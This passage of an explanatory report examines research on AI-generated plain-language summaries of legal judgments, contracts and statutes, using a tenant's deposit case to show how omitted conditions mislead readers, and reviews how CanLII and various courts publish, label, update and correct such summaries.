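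The researchers first compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with newspapers, film scripts and academic papers. The contracts had far more clauses inserted in the middle of other clauses, rare words, passive verbs and unusual capitalisation. The researchers then ran two experiments with 184 people, according to the abstract on beSpacific, a legal research site. They gave non-lawyers either legal wording or a version with the same meaning but some of these features changed, then tested what the readers understood and remembered.

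MIT, where the team worked, reported that removing the centre-embedding helped most. In one example, a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" comes between a payment and the tax on it, and the revised version moves the definition to its own sentence. Replacing rare words with common ones, such as "lessee" with "tenant", also helped. Passive verbs and capital letters made no difference, so only turning passive sentences into active ones will probably not help readers much.

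*What did I sign?*, an earlier study by the same group (Martínez, Mollica and colleagues), found that legal wording is even harder for people with less reading experience, and that simpler wording helps readers at every level.

Lawyers also struggle with legal language. In a 2023 follow-up, more than 100 lawyers recalled about 45% of a contract in legal language and over 50% of a plain version, MIT reports. Non-lawyers recalled about 38% and 45 to 50%, respectively. A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as equally enforceable as those in legal language. Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, by a contract-drafting specialist, calls the follow-up's design flawed and its conclusions misleading.

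Laypeople have this habit too. In a 2024 study with 286 participants, people asked to write official laws wrote in a more convoluted way, according to The Living Library's *Even laypeople use legalese*. Nobody seems to have run the same test on language models, but it is probably safer to tell a model who the reader is than to ask it to sound official.

These rewrites kept the content of the contracts, so they are good evidence that a writer can remove much of the difficulty without changing the law. But non-lawyers still forgot at least half of what they read in the plain versions, and judgments are difficult in ways that contracts aren't. For *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 people in China who had been involved in legal proceedings and had no legal training. The parts of a judgment they most often found difficult were the assessment of evidence (24 people), references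 to statutes (23) and the court's reasoning (22). One man who had lost his case complained that AI tools only explained "dictionary terms". He wanted to know why the judge had found his screenshots of money transfers insufficient, which shorter sentences would not have explained.

### Summarising first, then simplifying

The best-known system for simplifying judgments comes from Ash, Kesari and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Legalese*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 prominent US Supreme Court cases, about abortion, affirmative action, police searches, trade unions and gay and transgender rights. The model works in three steps:

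1. It reduces the facts of the case, taken from the Oyez website, to one or two sentences.
2. It summarises the arguments in the court's syllabus in up to 2,000 words, starting with what the case is about and defining legal jargon at the end.
3. It rewrites the result in at most ten short paragraphs at a seventh-grade reading level, for readers aged about 12 or 13, and again defines the jargon.

The researchers used the syllabus because GPT-4 could handle only about 6,000 words at a time, including its answer, at the time of the study, and most of the opinions were longer. A current model could read the whole opinion and might produce the plain-language version in one step. Separate steps are still useful because a lawyer can correct the long summary before the model simplifies it.

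The researchers expanded the instructions by trial and error. When they asked only for the key arguments in *Dobbs*, the 2022 abortion case, the model used "petitioners" and "rational-basis review" without explaining either. They then told it to define jargon and gave four examples. It also defined other terms, including "stare decisis", the principle that courts follow earlier decisions. The final plain-language version of *Dobbs* has about 600 words.

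A legally trained reader who knew the cases read all the summaries and was satisfied with them. They nevertheless contain errors that a lay reader could not detect:

- The summary of *Schuette*, on affirmative action in Michigan, reports that courts had stopped the University of Michigan from using race in admissions. The Supreme Court had rejected the university's undergraduate scheme but upheld the law school's.
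- The summary of *Jones*, on tracking a suspect's car, reports that "the court" let the police use data from public roads. This was the trial court, and the Supreme Court ruled against the police.
- The summary of *Riley*, on searching mobile phones, defines "categorical-rule law", which is not a legal term.

Definitions need a separate check because the model usually supplies them from its general knowledge, and a source link can't confirm a definition that isn't in the source.

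### What a readability score measures

Ash and colleagues scored their texts with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula from 1948 in which a higher score means an easier text:

Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

The paper prints the constant as 206.185, apparently a misprint, which would lower every score by 0.65. The judge's sentence about the deposit has 31 words and 54 syllables, so its score is:

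206.835 − 1.015 × 31 − 84.6 × (54 / 31) = 206.835 − 31.5 − 147.4 = 28.0

Here is the same sentence with two plain versions:

| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's sentence | 31 | 1.74 | 28.0 |
| "The landlord must pay the tenant a penalty. He registered her deposit late, and she had sent him a written demand." | 10.5 | 1.48 | 71.3 |
| "Did your landlord register your deposit late? Then he must pay you a penalty." | 7 | 1.50 | 72.8 |

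The third text has the best readability score, but a tenant who followed it would go to court without the written demand she needs. The formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so it would give the second text the same score if "landlord" and "tenant" changed places.

The AI versions of the Supreme Court cases scored about 65. The researchers describe this as plain English for readers aged 13 to 15, slightly above the level they had asked for. The court's syllabuses scored about 40, and summaries by legal professionals on Justia, a free legal website, scored about 30. The long summaries from the second step, which were made from the syllabuses, scored only about 15. Summarising had therefore made the text harder to read, and all of the improvement came from the rewriting.

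Such scores are also a poor guide to what readers find easy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation was 0.29 for Flesch Reading Ease, so the score accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings. It was 0.16 for Flesch-Kincaid, a related formula that gives a school grade. Readers gave one summary about a lung disease 4.05 out of 5, while most formulas put it at college level or above. The summary used the disease's full medical name but explained it as "a very serious lung disease".

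Legal summaries probably have the same problem, although the test didn't include any. A writer who keeps and explains a necessary legal term may get a worse score than one who drops it. Five language models matched the human ratings better, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.56, but they too rated how easy a text looks, not whether readers understand it correctly.

### Readers of 15 Supreme Court cases

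Ash and colleagues tested what people understood in a July 2023 experiment with 120 participants, half of whom had college degrees. Each participant read summaries of five cases, one from each area of law, and was randomly given either the AI version or the Justia summary for each case. They then had to name the area of law and say which way the court had ruled, for example for or against abortion rights.

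Nearly everyone got the area of law right. Overall, 74% of answers about which way the court ruled were correct. With the AI version, about 80% were correct, 10.7 percentage points more than with Justia. Readers also found the AI versions clearer, more often thought the amount of detail was right, and were more willing to share them. The differences in clarity and sharing were larger among people without a college degree.

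These percentages overstate how many readers knew the answer, because the question had only two possible answers and half of all guesses would be right. If everyone who didn't know the answer guessed at random, about 60% knew it after reading the AI version and 38% after reading Justia's. By this estimate, the AI version helped more than the raw scores show, but two in five of its readers still didn't know who had won.

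Some readers may have already known the rulings, because the cases were famous and *Dobbs* had been front-page news a year earlier. Readers were randomly assigned a version, so this doesn't explain the difference between the versions, but the percentages could be much lower for an obscure case about deposits. The model also started from syllabuses written by the court's staff, so it didn't have to find the decisive facts in a long opinion, which is where earlier tests found most omissions.

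A more serious limitation is that the researchers prompted GPT-4 to write "to persuade a reader to agree with the logic and conclusion". They added this instruction because GPT-4 had put its own counterarguments and commentary into earlier drafts. It is easier to tell who won from a text that gives only the winning side's arguments, so part of the gain may come from one-sidedness instead of simpler language, and the paper's comparison can't separate the two effects. The paper criticises existing summaries for leaving out dissents, but its own prompts cover only the majority's view. A court or charity that copied the prompt would be publishing text written to persuade readers that the ruling was right.

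### Faster reading and greater confidence

*JudgmentLens* is a program that shows the original text of a judgment next to a short summary, a timeline, a diagram of the reasoning and a table that separates the evidence the court accepted from the evidence it rejected. Each item links to its source passage. Readers can choose a beginner's mode that explains legal terms, and can ask a chatbot about the case.

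Chen and colleagues tested it with 16 people who had no legal education. Each read one 14-page Chinese theft judgment as an ordinary PDF and another in the program, with the order and the cases varied between readers. Readers answered five two-point questions about each judgment.

| Measure | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Readers' rating of their own understanding (out of 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
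| Workload (out of 7, lower is better) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

The first three differences are too large to be plausibly due to chance. The last might be due to chance (p = 0.073 after adjustment for four outcomes), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.11 points to a gain of 2.24. With only 16 readers, the test could easily have missed a real improvement. People worked faster and felt that they understood more, but the test did not establish whether they actually understood more.

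The questions tested understanding better than a choice between two outcomes would. One required readers to add a fine of 3,000 yuan to 8,400 in illegal proceeds to find the total a defendant had to pay. Others were about why the court had rejected a piece of evidence and how long a defendant had to appeal. But all the readers had studied at college or university level and none was over 35, so they were not typical of people facing a court case. The researchers had also checked the AI's output by hand, so the results don't show how errors in it would affect readers.

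Eleven of the 16 participants ranked the short summary as the most useful part of the program. In a later exercise, they used the DeepSeek chatbot with a PDF. One found it hard to think of questions without first knowing which parts of the case were important. A tenant who didn't know that written demands matter would have the same difficulty with a chatbot.

A much larger trial at Google, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), also found a modest gain in understanding and a rise in confidence. The 4,563 participants read short texts on law, medicine, finance and other subjects they had not studied, then answered five-option multiple-choice questions. Those who read the original texts answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.2% for those who read versions simplified by Gemini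 1.5 Flash. The gain was 14.6 points for medical research papers but only 3.5 for legal texts.

Readers of the simplified texts were also more confident in their answers, and the increase was statistically significant for legal texts. But most answers across the whole trial were still wrong, and people who misunderstand a legal text are less likely to ask for help if they feel sure they understood it.

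Google designed its system to lose as little information as possible. One model rated how easy each rewrite was to read, while another split the original into separate claims and checked whether each one appeared in the rewrite. The developers used the results to improve the instructions over 824 rounds. The scoring deducted 2 points for a missing claim and 4 for a false addition. These weights are too lenient on omissions for a legal text, though they are reasonable for general reading. Leaving out the written demand would lose half as many points as inventing a minor fact, even though the omission would do a tenant far more harm.

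### Conditions and exceptions in Vietnamese statutes

Statutes are a harder test of simplification than famous judgments, because almost every sentence contains a condition. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning*, Le (2026) asked four models to explain 60 complex articles from Vietnam's penal code, civil code and land law to a layperson, with a practical example for each. Each model explained every article twice, for a total of 480 explanations. Law students rated the explanations' accuracy and marked the errors, and 253 people without legal expertise rated their readability.

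| Model | Readability (1–5) | Accuracy (1–5) | Core elements omitted | Exceptions omitted | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4.93 | 4.39 | 0 | 21 | 89 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.78 | 4.71 | 28 | 19 | 196 |
| GPT-4o | 4.55 | 3.78 | 31 | 22 | 168 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.41 | 4.65 | 21 | 23 | 141 |

A core element is a condition, right, duty or person that the rule depends on, so the tenant's written demand would count as one. Le names incorrect examples (110) and misinterpreted terms (98) as the most common errors, but counts missing core elements and missing exceptions separately. Together, those two kinds of omission make up 165 of the 594 errors, more than either. Another 73 errors were oversimplifications that lost an important legal point, and GPT-4o made 48 of them.

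Lay readers gave Grok-1 almost full marks, though it left out 21 exceptions in 120 explanations. They evidently didn't notice the omissions, and had no reason to, since an explanation is easier to read without its exceptions. Even the law students' accuracy scores didn't show how many errors a model made. Claude 3 Opus had the best average score and the most errors, because it explained the simple parts of an article correctly and the difficult parts incorrectly.

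Examples were a particular weakness. The 110 incorrect ones fitted the article but reached the wrong legal conclusion, and another 57 didn't fit it at all. A lawyer should check every example, because an example is often what a lay reader remembers. If a plain-language version describes a tenant who phones her landlord and then wins the penalty, readers may copy her, even if the text above mentions a written demand.

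Le concludes that there is a trade-off between readability and accuracy. The figures don't clearly support this, since Grok-1 had both the highest readability and the fewest errors. The models are also old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Nobody tested whether the 253 readers had understood the law.

### Rewriting the deposit ruling

Ash and colleagues also believe that a simpler text must give up some precision. This is true when simplifying means leaving things out, but much less so when it means untangling sentences and replacing rare words. The experiments on contracts changed the wording and kept the meaning. A writer who wants a short text can cut the parties' names, the procedural history and the arguments that made no difference, but must keep the conditions.

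Here is a bad plain-language version of the deposit ruling:

> If your landlord registers your deposit late, he has to pay you 3,600. You can ask him for the money and take him to court if he refuses.

The plain-language version is friendly and easy to read, but a tenant who followed it could lose. It presents the penalty from one case as a fixed sum for everyone and leaves out the appeal. Its worst mistake is harder to spot. It changes "written demand" to "ask", so a tenant who phones her landlord will think she has done what the law requires. An automated checker might still mark the demand as present.

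A better version would be:

> A court has ordered a landlord to pay his tenant a penalty of 3,600 because he registered her deposit late. She won only because she had first sent him a written demand. You can claim this penalty only if you send your landlord a written demand before you go to court. Asking in person or by phone is not enough. The landlord has appealed. He does not have to pay during the appeal, and the result could change. We last checked this on 3 March.

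This version is more than twice as long, and nearly all the extra words are there to prevent mistakes. It keeps "registered" and "written demand" because they describe what the statute requires. It replaces "liable", "served" and "commencement of proceedings" with ordinary words that mean the same thing here. The sentence about phoning follows directly from the word "written", though it isn't in the judgment.

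The writer shouldn't give advice that the law doesn't support. The judgment concerned a letter, and the statute may not accept email, so the writer should check before writing "a letter or an email". If the writer can't find out, the text should recommend a letter and say that the court didn't decide about email. A model generating helpful advice can easily invent a rule that allows email.

### Asking readers to apply the rule

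Someone who had read only the bad version would know that the tenant won and would correctly answer a question like the one in the Supreme Court experiment, but would still go to court without a written demand. A useful test therefore has to include questions about what readers would do.

The test readers should be people who rent their homes and have no legal training. They should keep the text in front of them, as they would in real life. The questions could describe situations like these:

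| Situation | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Your landlord registered your deposit late. You have never contacted him about it. Would you get the penalty if you sued today? | No, you must send a written demand first | The condition is missing or easy to overlook |
| He registered it late, and you phoned him to ask for the penalty. Would you get it if you sued today? | No, the demand must be in writing | "Written" is missing or not prominent enough |
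| He registered it on time, and you sent a written demand. Would you get the penalty? | No, he registered it on time | The text makes the demand seem sufficient by itself |
| He registered it late, you sent a written demand, and then you sued. Would you have a good claim? | Yes, unless the appeal changes the rule | The warnings are putting people off valid claims |
| Could the result of the case in the text still change? | Yes, the landlord has appealed | The appeal is missing or unclear |

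Readers should give a reason for each answer, because a guess has an even chance of being right. They should also say how sure they are. A confident wrong answer is the most dangerous result, because the reader would act on it.

A small test is enough to find the worst problems. If a sentence misleads 30% of readers, the chance that at least one of eight test readers misreads it is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. The writer can then fix the sentence and try it on eight new people. Proving that one version is better than another takes many more readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in correct answers to one question, a researcher needs about 150 readers for each version.

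The last question should be about the reader's own home: "Could you claim this penalty from your landlord, and what would you do first?" A lawyer has to mark each answer individually, which is expensive, but readers will bring up facts that the writer never thought of. One may have shared the deposit with a flatmate, another's landlord may have sold the building, and a third may have sent her demand as a text message. If the judgment doesn't settle these points, the right answer is that the reader needs advice, and the plain-language version should say where to get it.

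## Publishing AI summaries for the public

A housing charity can test a plain-language version of a legal document on eight tenants before publishing it. According to Lexum's *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections*, CanLII, Canada's free legal database, added more than 950,000 AI summaries in one recent round. That is too many to test on readers. A publisher on this scale has to accept that some summaries are wrong, so it needs a way to find and fix the worst ones.

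### How CanLII's summaries work

The Federation of Law Societies of Canada founded CanLII as a non-profit in 2001. The site has decisions from every Canadian court and more than 300 tribunals, along with statutes and regulations. The Law Foundation of Ontario reports that the site had nearly 23 million visits in 2025. Lexum, which makes the summaries, has belonged to CanLII since 2018.

Each case summary covers the facts, the procedural history, both sides' arguments, the legal issues, the outcome and the reasons. It is labelled as AI-generated and links to the passages it relies on. Statute summaries contain only an overview and an outline of the provisions with section numbers, according to the Action Committee's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence in Common Legal Research Tools*.

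The summary of the deposit case could include the written demand under both facts and reasons, while the outline of the statute might list only "Penalty for late registration" and a section number. From the outline, a tenant would know where to look, but not that she had to write to her landlord first.

According to Lexum's *From AI Summaries to AI Enrichments*, CanLII has also begun to show AI summaries of two or three sentences in its search results, each under an AI-written title. Some people will read only these summaries, which have the least room for conditions such as the written demand.

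### From Saskatchewan to the whole country

Lexum began summarising Saskatchewan cases in April 2023, partly funded by the province's law foundation, according to *Lexum pilot project using AI to summarize cases expands* (Sobowale, 2023). Foundations in other provinces then paid for summaries of their own provinces' cases. Lexum's *AI-Powered Case Analysis Added on CanLII for All Case Law* reports that by 2024 the collection included 213,000 decisions from Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba and Prince Edward Island, or 97% to 99% of each province's case law. The latest round added about 500,000 summaries of federal decisions.

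New Brunswick is officially bilingual, but many of its decisions exist in only one language. Lexum used an AI model to produce about 23,200 summaries of these decisions in the other language, as described in its *New Brunswick, Newfoundland & Labrador and Northwest Territories Consolidated Statutes and Regulations*. The model wrote each summary directly from the original decision instead of translating the existing summary.

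This prevents a mistake in the first summary from passing into the second, but it also allows the two to differ. The French summary of the deposit case might mention the written demand while the English one leaves it out, and few readers would open both.

CanLII is adding the bilingual summaries to its search index, so people who search in French can now find decisions that exist only in English.

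### What "90% accurate" meant

In December 2023 Sobowale reported that the program had "a 90 percent accuracy rate" but did not define accuracy. If the figure means that 90% of the summaries had no errors, a collection the size of New Brunswick's would contain about 2,300 faulty summaries.

It could also mean that 90% of the individual statements were correct. If each summary had 12 statements and errors occurred independently, only 28% of the summaries would be free of errors (0.9^12), and about 16,700 of the 23,200 would contain at least one wrong statement. If the checkers looked only at what the summaries stated, they would have counted a summary that omitted the written demand as accurate.

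These are illustrations, not estimates of CanLII's current error rate. The pilot used a 2023 model, and Lexum has since moved to a newer one and rewritten its prompts. Lexum reports that the summaries now handle references better and name the parties more consistently, but its announcement includes no new accuracy rate.

Pierre-Paul Lemyre, a vice-president at Lexum, told Sobowale that the pilot program did better on cases with up to two or three legal issues, and that with several it could "mix them up or ignore some of them". He also said that hallucinations would not be a problem because the program used only the case file. That restriction makes fabrications less likely but doesn't prevent misstatements.

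Lexum reports a completion rate of about 95% for the New Brunswick summaries. Roughly 1,180 documents were left out, mostly because they were too short or the output was invalid. The rate does not measure accuracy, since a document counts as complete once it has a usable summary, even if the summary is wrong. In the latest round, the rate was 99% for federal decisions but only 73% for British Columbia's legislation. In the first four provinces, some of the missing decisions were too long for the program, and long decisions are the ones readers most need help with.

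In autumn 2024, the market research firm Lux Insights ran a seven-minute survey for CanLII, open to any adult user, and planned 16 longer interviews, according to the Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Evaluating AI-Generated Summaries on CanLII* (2024). In the firm's December 2025 study, users valued the summaries mainly for deciding whether a document was worth reading, and they trusted CanLII's AI more than general chatbots, partly because of the links. This is good evidence that people find the summaries useful, but users can't judge a summary's accuracy if they don't know what it left out.

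An accuracy test of the summaries would be affordable. According to the Action Committee, Lexum has already tested its AI tools on 500 decisions that editors had tagged by hand. Those tags are suitable for testing a program that assigns keywords, but to test summaries, lawyers would have to list the conditions behind each of the 500 outcomes and check whether the summaries include them in both languages.

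### How other publishers do it

Other courts and publishers have chosen different safeguards, partly because most of them publish far less.

| Publisher | What it offers | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| CanLII | Summaries of cases and statutes in English and French | Label, source links and a feedback form |
| Copyright Board of Canada | Summaries of 528 decisions and licences | Label marking them as automatic and unofficial |
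| ICLR, England | 100-word summaries for subscribers | Ban on citing them in court |
| Nova Scotia Court of Appeal | Summaries in the headnotes of its decisions | Staff edit them, and the judge approves them |
| Arizona Supreme Court | Short videos about its rulings | The justices approve the script |
| Allahabad High Court, India | 100,000 judgments translated into Hindi | Panel of people to vet translations |

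The Copyright Board shows that an official body can publish summaries without giving them official status. Its staff can generate them in the software they already use to publish decisions, and Lexum's *The Copyright Board of Canada Provides Users With AI-Generated Summaries* promotes this as needing no new employees. New Mexico has used the same approach for all its case law since the 1990s.

ICLR limits its AI summaries to unreported judgments, which no series of law reports has covered. If a series later reports the case, catchwords indicating its subject replace the AI summary. This is a sensible use of AI because these cases would otherwise have no summary, but only paying subscribers benefit.

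For many years, legal librarians wrote reader-friendly abstracts of the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal's decisions. The AI-assisted headnotes continue that service, and the court's publication manager revises the drafts under the judge's direction. CanLII now has its own automatic summaries of Nova Scotia cases, so one appeal can have two AI-assisted summaries, only one of which the judge has approved. Readers need a label showing which one they are reading.

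Arizona's highest court began using two computer-generated presenters, Daniel and Victoria, in March 2025, after a public backlash over a confusing abortion ruling (Govindarao, 2025). The court's communications director said that the presenters do not interpret the opinions and that the whole bench approves the news release behind each script, Newsday reported. But ChatGPT does some of the interpreting. Chief Justice Ann Timmer gives it the opinion, asks for a version at an eighth-grade reading level, makes small changes and sends the result to the other justices (Phoenix New Times, *Arizona court explained death penalty ruling with ‘dystopian’ AI video*). Their approval is a strong check on the summary, because they decided the case.

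The videos' presentation drew more criticism than their content. In August 2025 Daniel announced that the court had upheld a man's death sentence, and viewers objected to hearing this from what one called a "glorified cartoon". Timmer called the criticism fair and considered adding warnings or using more serious-looking presenters. The videos have also reached few people, averaging just over 400 views each.

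### Translating the whole judgment

The Allahabad High Court, in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, translates full judgments into Hindi and publishes them free on its website. It had published 100,000 by October 2026, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026). *Call For Applications* (Malhotra, 2026) reports that the court advertised in July for retired judicial officers, advocates and law graduates to check the AI translations.

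A full translation of the deposit judgment would include the written demand unless the model skipped a sentence, so omissions should be much rarer than in a summary. But the Hindi text would be as long and difficult as the original. In September 2026, India's Supreme Court launched a Hindi information service that offers case summaries as well as important judgments, according to The New Indian Express' *‘For common cause’* (2026). A reader with both can learn what the case is about from the summary and check the ruling's conditions in the translation.

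One wrong word in a translation can change a rule. If "written demand" became "request", the translation would have the same fault as the bad plain-language version in the previous section. Canada's federal courts tested three translation tools for six months in 2024, and specialist legal translators graded the results for 62 decisions in 13 areas of law. The courts chose one tool, and a legal translator still reviews every decision sentence by sentence, according to the Action Committee's *Repository of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiatives in Canadian Courts and Tribunals*.

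### Automatic summaries, editing or plainer judgments

Editing every summary is realistic for an appeal court but not for CanLII. Carefully checking 950,000 summaries, at the 43 minutes each estimated earlier, would take about 680,000 hours, or a year's work for some 400 people. Without unreviewed summaries, the public would therefore usually have no free summary.

That argument for automatic publication is good when a lawyer is sorting cases, because an omission does little harm if the lawyer goes on to read the judgment. It is weaker when the reader is a tenant who will read only the summary. A confidently worded summary that omits the written demand could lead her to go to court, whereas with no summary she might go to an advice centre.

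A publisher can choose which summaries to have checked. CanLII already sorts decisions by area of law and could also count how often people open each one. It could have lawyers check the 5,000 most-read summaries on housing, debt, family law and benefits, where many readers have no lawyer. This would take about 3,600 hours, roughly a year's work for two people. The other summaries could stay online, labelled as unchecked.

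In *¿Una AlIAda del Lenguaje Claro?*, a bulletin on plain language from the Poder Judicial de Chile, Iria da Cunha says in an interview that human validation of the AI's output is indispensable. This requirement is reasonable for a court's own explanations, because readers will assume that the court stands behind them. Applying it to everything a publisher puts online would end projects like CanLII's.

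Judges could also write more plainly. The judge knows which facts decided the case, and a plain judgment has legal force, so readers wouldn't have to rely on a separate summary that might differ from it. But judges also write for the parties' lawyers and for the court that may hear an appeal, and both need the detail. Plainer writing from now on also wouldn't make the millions of decisions already published any easier to read.

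Guzmán Álvarez and Di Gennaro, from the civil chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court, argue in *Judicial decision intelligibility as a condition of access to justice* that a well-reasoned decision can remain unintelligible to the vulnerable person it affects, and that plain-language techniques don't close this gap.

A cheaper reform is for the judge to write one plain paragraph at the start of each judgment. In the deposit case it might read:

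> The landlord must pay the tenant 3,600. He registered her deposit late, and she sent him a written demand before she sued. Without that demand, she would have lost.

This would take a few minutes and would also help AI summaries, because a model is less likely to miss the decisive fact when it is in the first paragraph.

### Labels and links

The label "AI-generated" describes how a summary was made but not whether anyone checked it. The Nova Scotia headnotes and CanLII's summaries both begin as AI drafts, but they deserve different amounts of trust. A more useful label would be "AI wrote this summary, and no lawyer has checked it" or "AI drafted this summary, and the judge approved it." The label should also appear in search results, where people read the shortest version.

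Links should lead to the exact paragraph, not the top of the judgment. In the deposit case, a prominent link marked "What you must do before claiming" would help a tenant more than a dozen links to the procedural history. Links can fail, for example when the court publishes a corrected version with different paragraph numbers.

### Updating after an appeal

A correct summary of the deposit judgment can become misleading four weeks after publication, when a court suspends the order. A line stating the order's current status would keep the summary up to date.

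| Date | Event | Status line in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | The court orders the landlord to pay | The landlord must pay 3,600. He can still appeal. |
| 2 March | A court suspends the order | The landlord has appealed and does not have to pay for now. The result could change. |
| October | The appeal court upholds the penalty | The landlord must pay 3,600. An appeal court has confirmed this. |

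The publisher can keep the status line separate from the account of the judgment, so that a person or a program can update the status without changing the explanation of the written demand. The status line should include the date it was last checked.

Learning about the suspension is difficult. CanLII displays a decision's treatment in later cases beside its text, which helps when an appeal court publishes a full judgment. But an order suspending payment may be a single page that never reaches a database of judgments. A publisher without access to the docket should therefore state on the page that the summary covers only the judgment of 2 February and that later orders may have changed the result.

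Statute summaries need updating after every amendment. If parliament removed the written-demand condition, an old summary that mentioned it would discourage tenants with good claims. Publishers also have to decide whether to regenerate old case summaries when better models become available. Lexum's improved prompts don't change a summary written in 2023 unless Lexum regenerates it, and the new version could omit a condition that the old one included.

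### Correcting mistakes

CanLII invites comments through a web form, and ICLR gives an email address. This takes little effort and should bring in reports of errors that a reader can see, such as a wrong name, but fewer reports of omissions. The parties and their lawyers are best placed to notice omissions, so a publisher could make it easy for them to object.

Correcting one error may require several changes. A case on CanLII can have a long summary in both English and French, a short summary, a title and keywords. If a lawyer reports that the English summary omits the written demand, someone has to check all of these. The corrected page should also show what changed and when, since people may already have acted on the earlier version.

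Increasingly, readers can also get summaries from chatbots, which publishers can't correct. A free connector from two Toronto universities lets people search Canadian cases inside ChatGPT or Claude and ask for summaries. In National Magazine's *AI tools for case law research keep getting better*, a lawyer who tried it on familiar Supreme Court cases was thoroughly impressed. But the chatbot writes a new summary for each person, so one reader's complaint doesn't improve the summary the next reader gets. The database also has gaps, and if an appeal decision is missing, the chatbot could report a result that was overturned on appeal.

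### People named in the cases

A judgment may mention someone's illness or debts in paragraph 60, where few people will see it. A summary can move that detail to the first line, and a search engine can then show it to an employer or neighbour. In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), Canada's Federal Court ordered the operator of a Romanian website to remove Canadian decisions containing personal information, which the site had republished and allowed search engines to index.

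A publisher can reduce the harm by writing "the tenant" and "the landlord" instead of names. This also makes a summary easier to follow, and a reader who needs the names can open the judgment. If a court later anonymises a decision, the publisher has to remove the name from every version of the summary, including the title.

Readers have privacy interests too. A tenant looking up how to sue her landlord may want to know that CanLII logs searches, pages visited and internet addresses for security. It keeps the logs for six months but doesn't use them to identify people.

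### Who answers for a mistake

If a summary falsely accuses a landlord of stealing deposits, the landlord may have a defamation claim against the publisher. The legal protection for court reports depends on accuracy, and labeling the text as AI-written doesn't make it accurate.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tenant who loses in court because a summary omitted the written demand would find it harder to recover her costs. The passenger was a customer asking about the airline's own prices, while the tenant used the database for free. The label and the link to the judgment would also support the argument that she should have checked the summary.

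In practice, the reader would probably bear the loss herself. This is a reason for publishers to put conditions and deadlines first in a summary, and to give a named person the authority to take down a dangerous summary the day someone reports it.

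## Whether people gain access to law

A publisher can put the written demand in the first line of its summary, and the next tenant may still never receive a penalty. Five things have to happen first:

1. She finds the judgment, the statute or a summary of one of them.
2. She understands it.
3. She sees that it applies to her, because her own landlord registered her deposit late.
4. She acts on it, by sending a written demand and suing if he refuses to pay.
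5. She gets a better result than she would have got otherwise.

Most research on AI summaries is about the second step. Evidence on the last two steps comes mainly from people who used chatbots to write court documents, so it covers much more than summaries.

### From finding a text to recognising a claim

CanLII's millions of visits suggest that people can find legal texts, though nobody knows how many of the visitors are laypeople. But people have to suspect that the law matters before they search for it. *Credible, Not Always Correct* cites surveys from several countries that have repeatedly found that people don't recognise a substantial share of their legal problems as legal. A tenant who thinks of late registration as sloppy paperwork won't look up a statute. A chatbot may help her more than a database, because she can describe what happened in her own words.

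The tests of plain-language versions found modest gains in understanding and clearer gains in confidence. Recognising that a rule applies is harder than understanding it, because it requires matching the rule to the facts. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports that Holli Sargeant, a Cambridge academic, analysed more than 3,800 queries from over 1,000 people to a legal tool built on GPT-4. In 70% of the queries, the user gave no facts. If a tenant asks only "Can I get a penalty for a late deposit?", the tool can state the rule but not whether she meets its conditions. A housing adviser would ask for the missing facts, such as whether she had written to her landlord.

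### The case that summaries widen access

Most people with a legal problem never see a housing adviser, so a summary should be compared with the help they would otherwise have, which is often none. The Legal Services Corporation, a major American provider of legal aid, estimates that low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92% of their civil legal problems. According to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), an estimated 75% of the 20 million civil cases that reach American state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. In England and Wales, cuts to legal aid have helped create "advice deserts", areas with no law centre, advice centre or legal aid practice.

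*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models the choice mathematically. A person can hire a lawyer, sue without one or give up, and picks whichever is worth most on average. Suppose the tenant could win 3,600. A lawyer gives her a 90% chance of winning but charges 4,000, so hiring one would lose her 760 on average. Alone she has a 50% chance, worth 1,800, but the work would be as bad for her as losing 2,000, so she gives up. If AI halves that burden to 1,000, suing alone is worth 800, and she sues.

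In the model, her chance of winning is fixed, but a bad summary can change it. If the summary leaves out the written demand and she never sends one, her chance is zero and she wastes 1,000. With these invented numbers, tenants as a group would still gain if fewer than 44% of them read a summary with that omission. This is the strongest argument for publishing imperfect summaries. It assumes that the tenants would otherwise have done nothing and would lose only their time if they lost the case, but in many courts the loser also pays a fee or part of the winner's costs.

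### Lawsuits without lawyers since 2022

The best data on whether people take legal action come from the American federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases had a self-represented party. The share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, and the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

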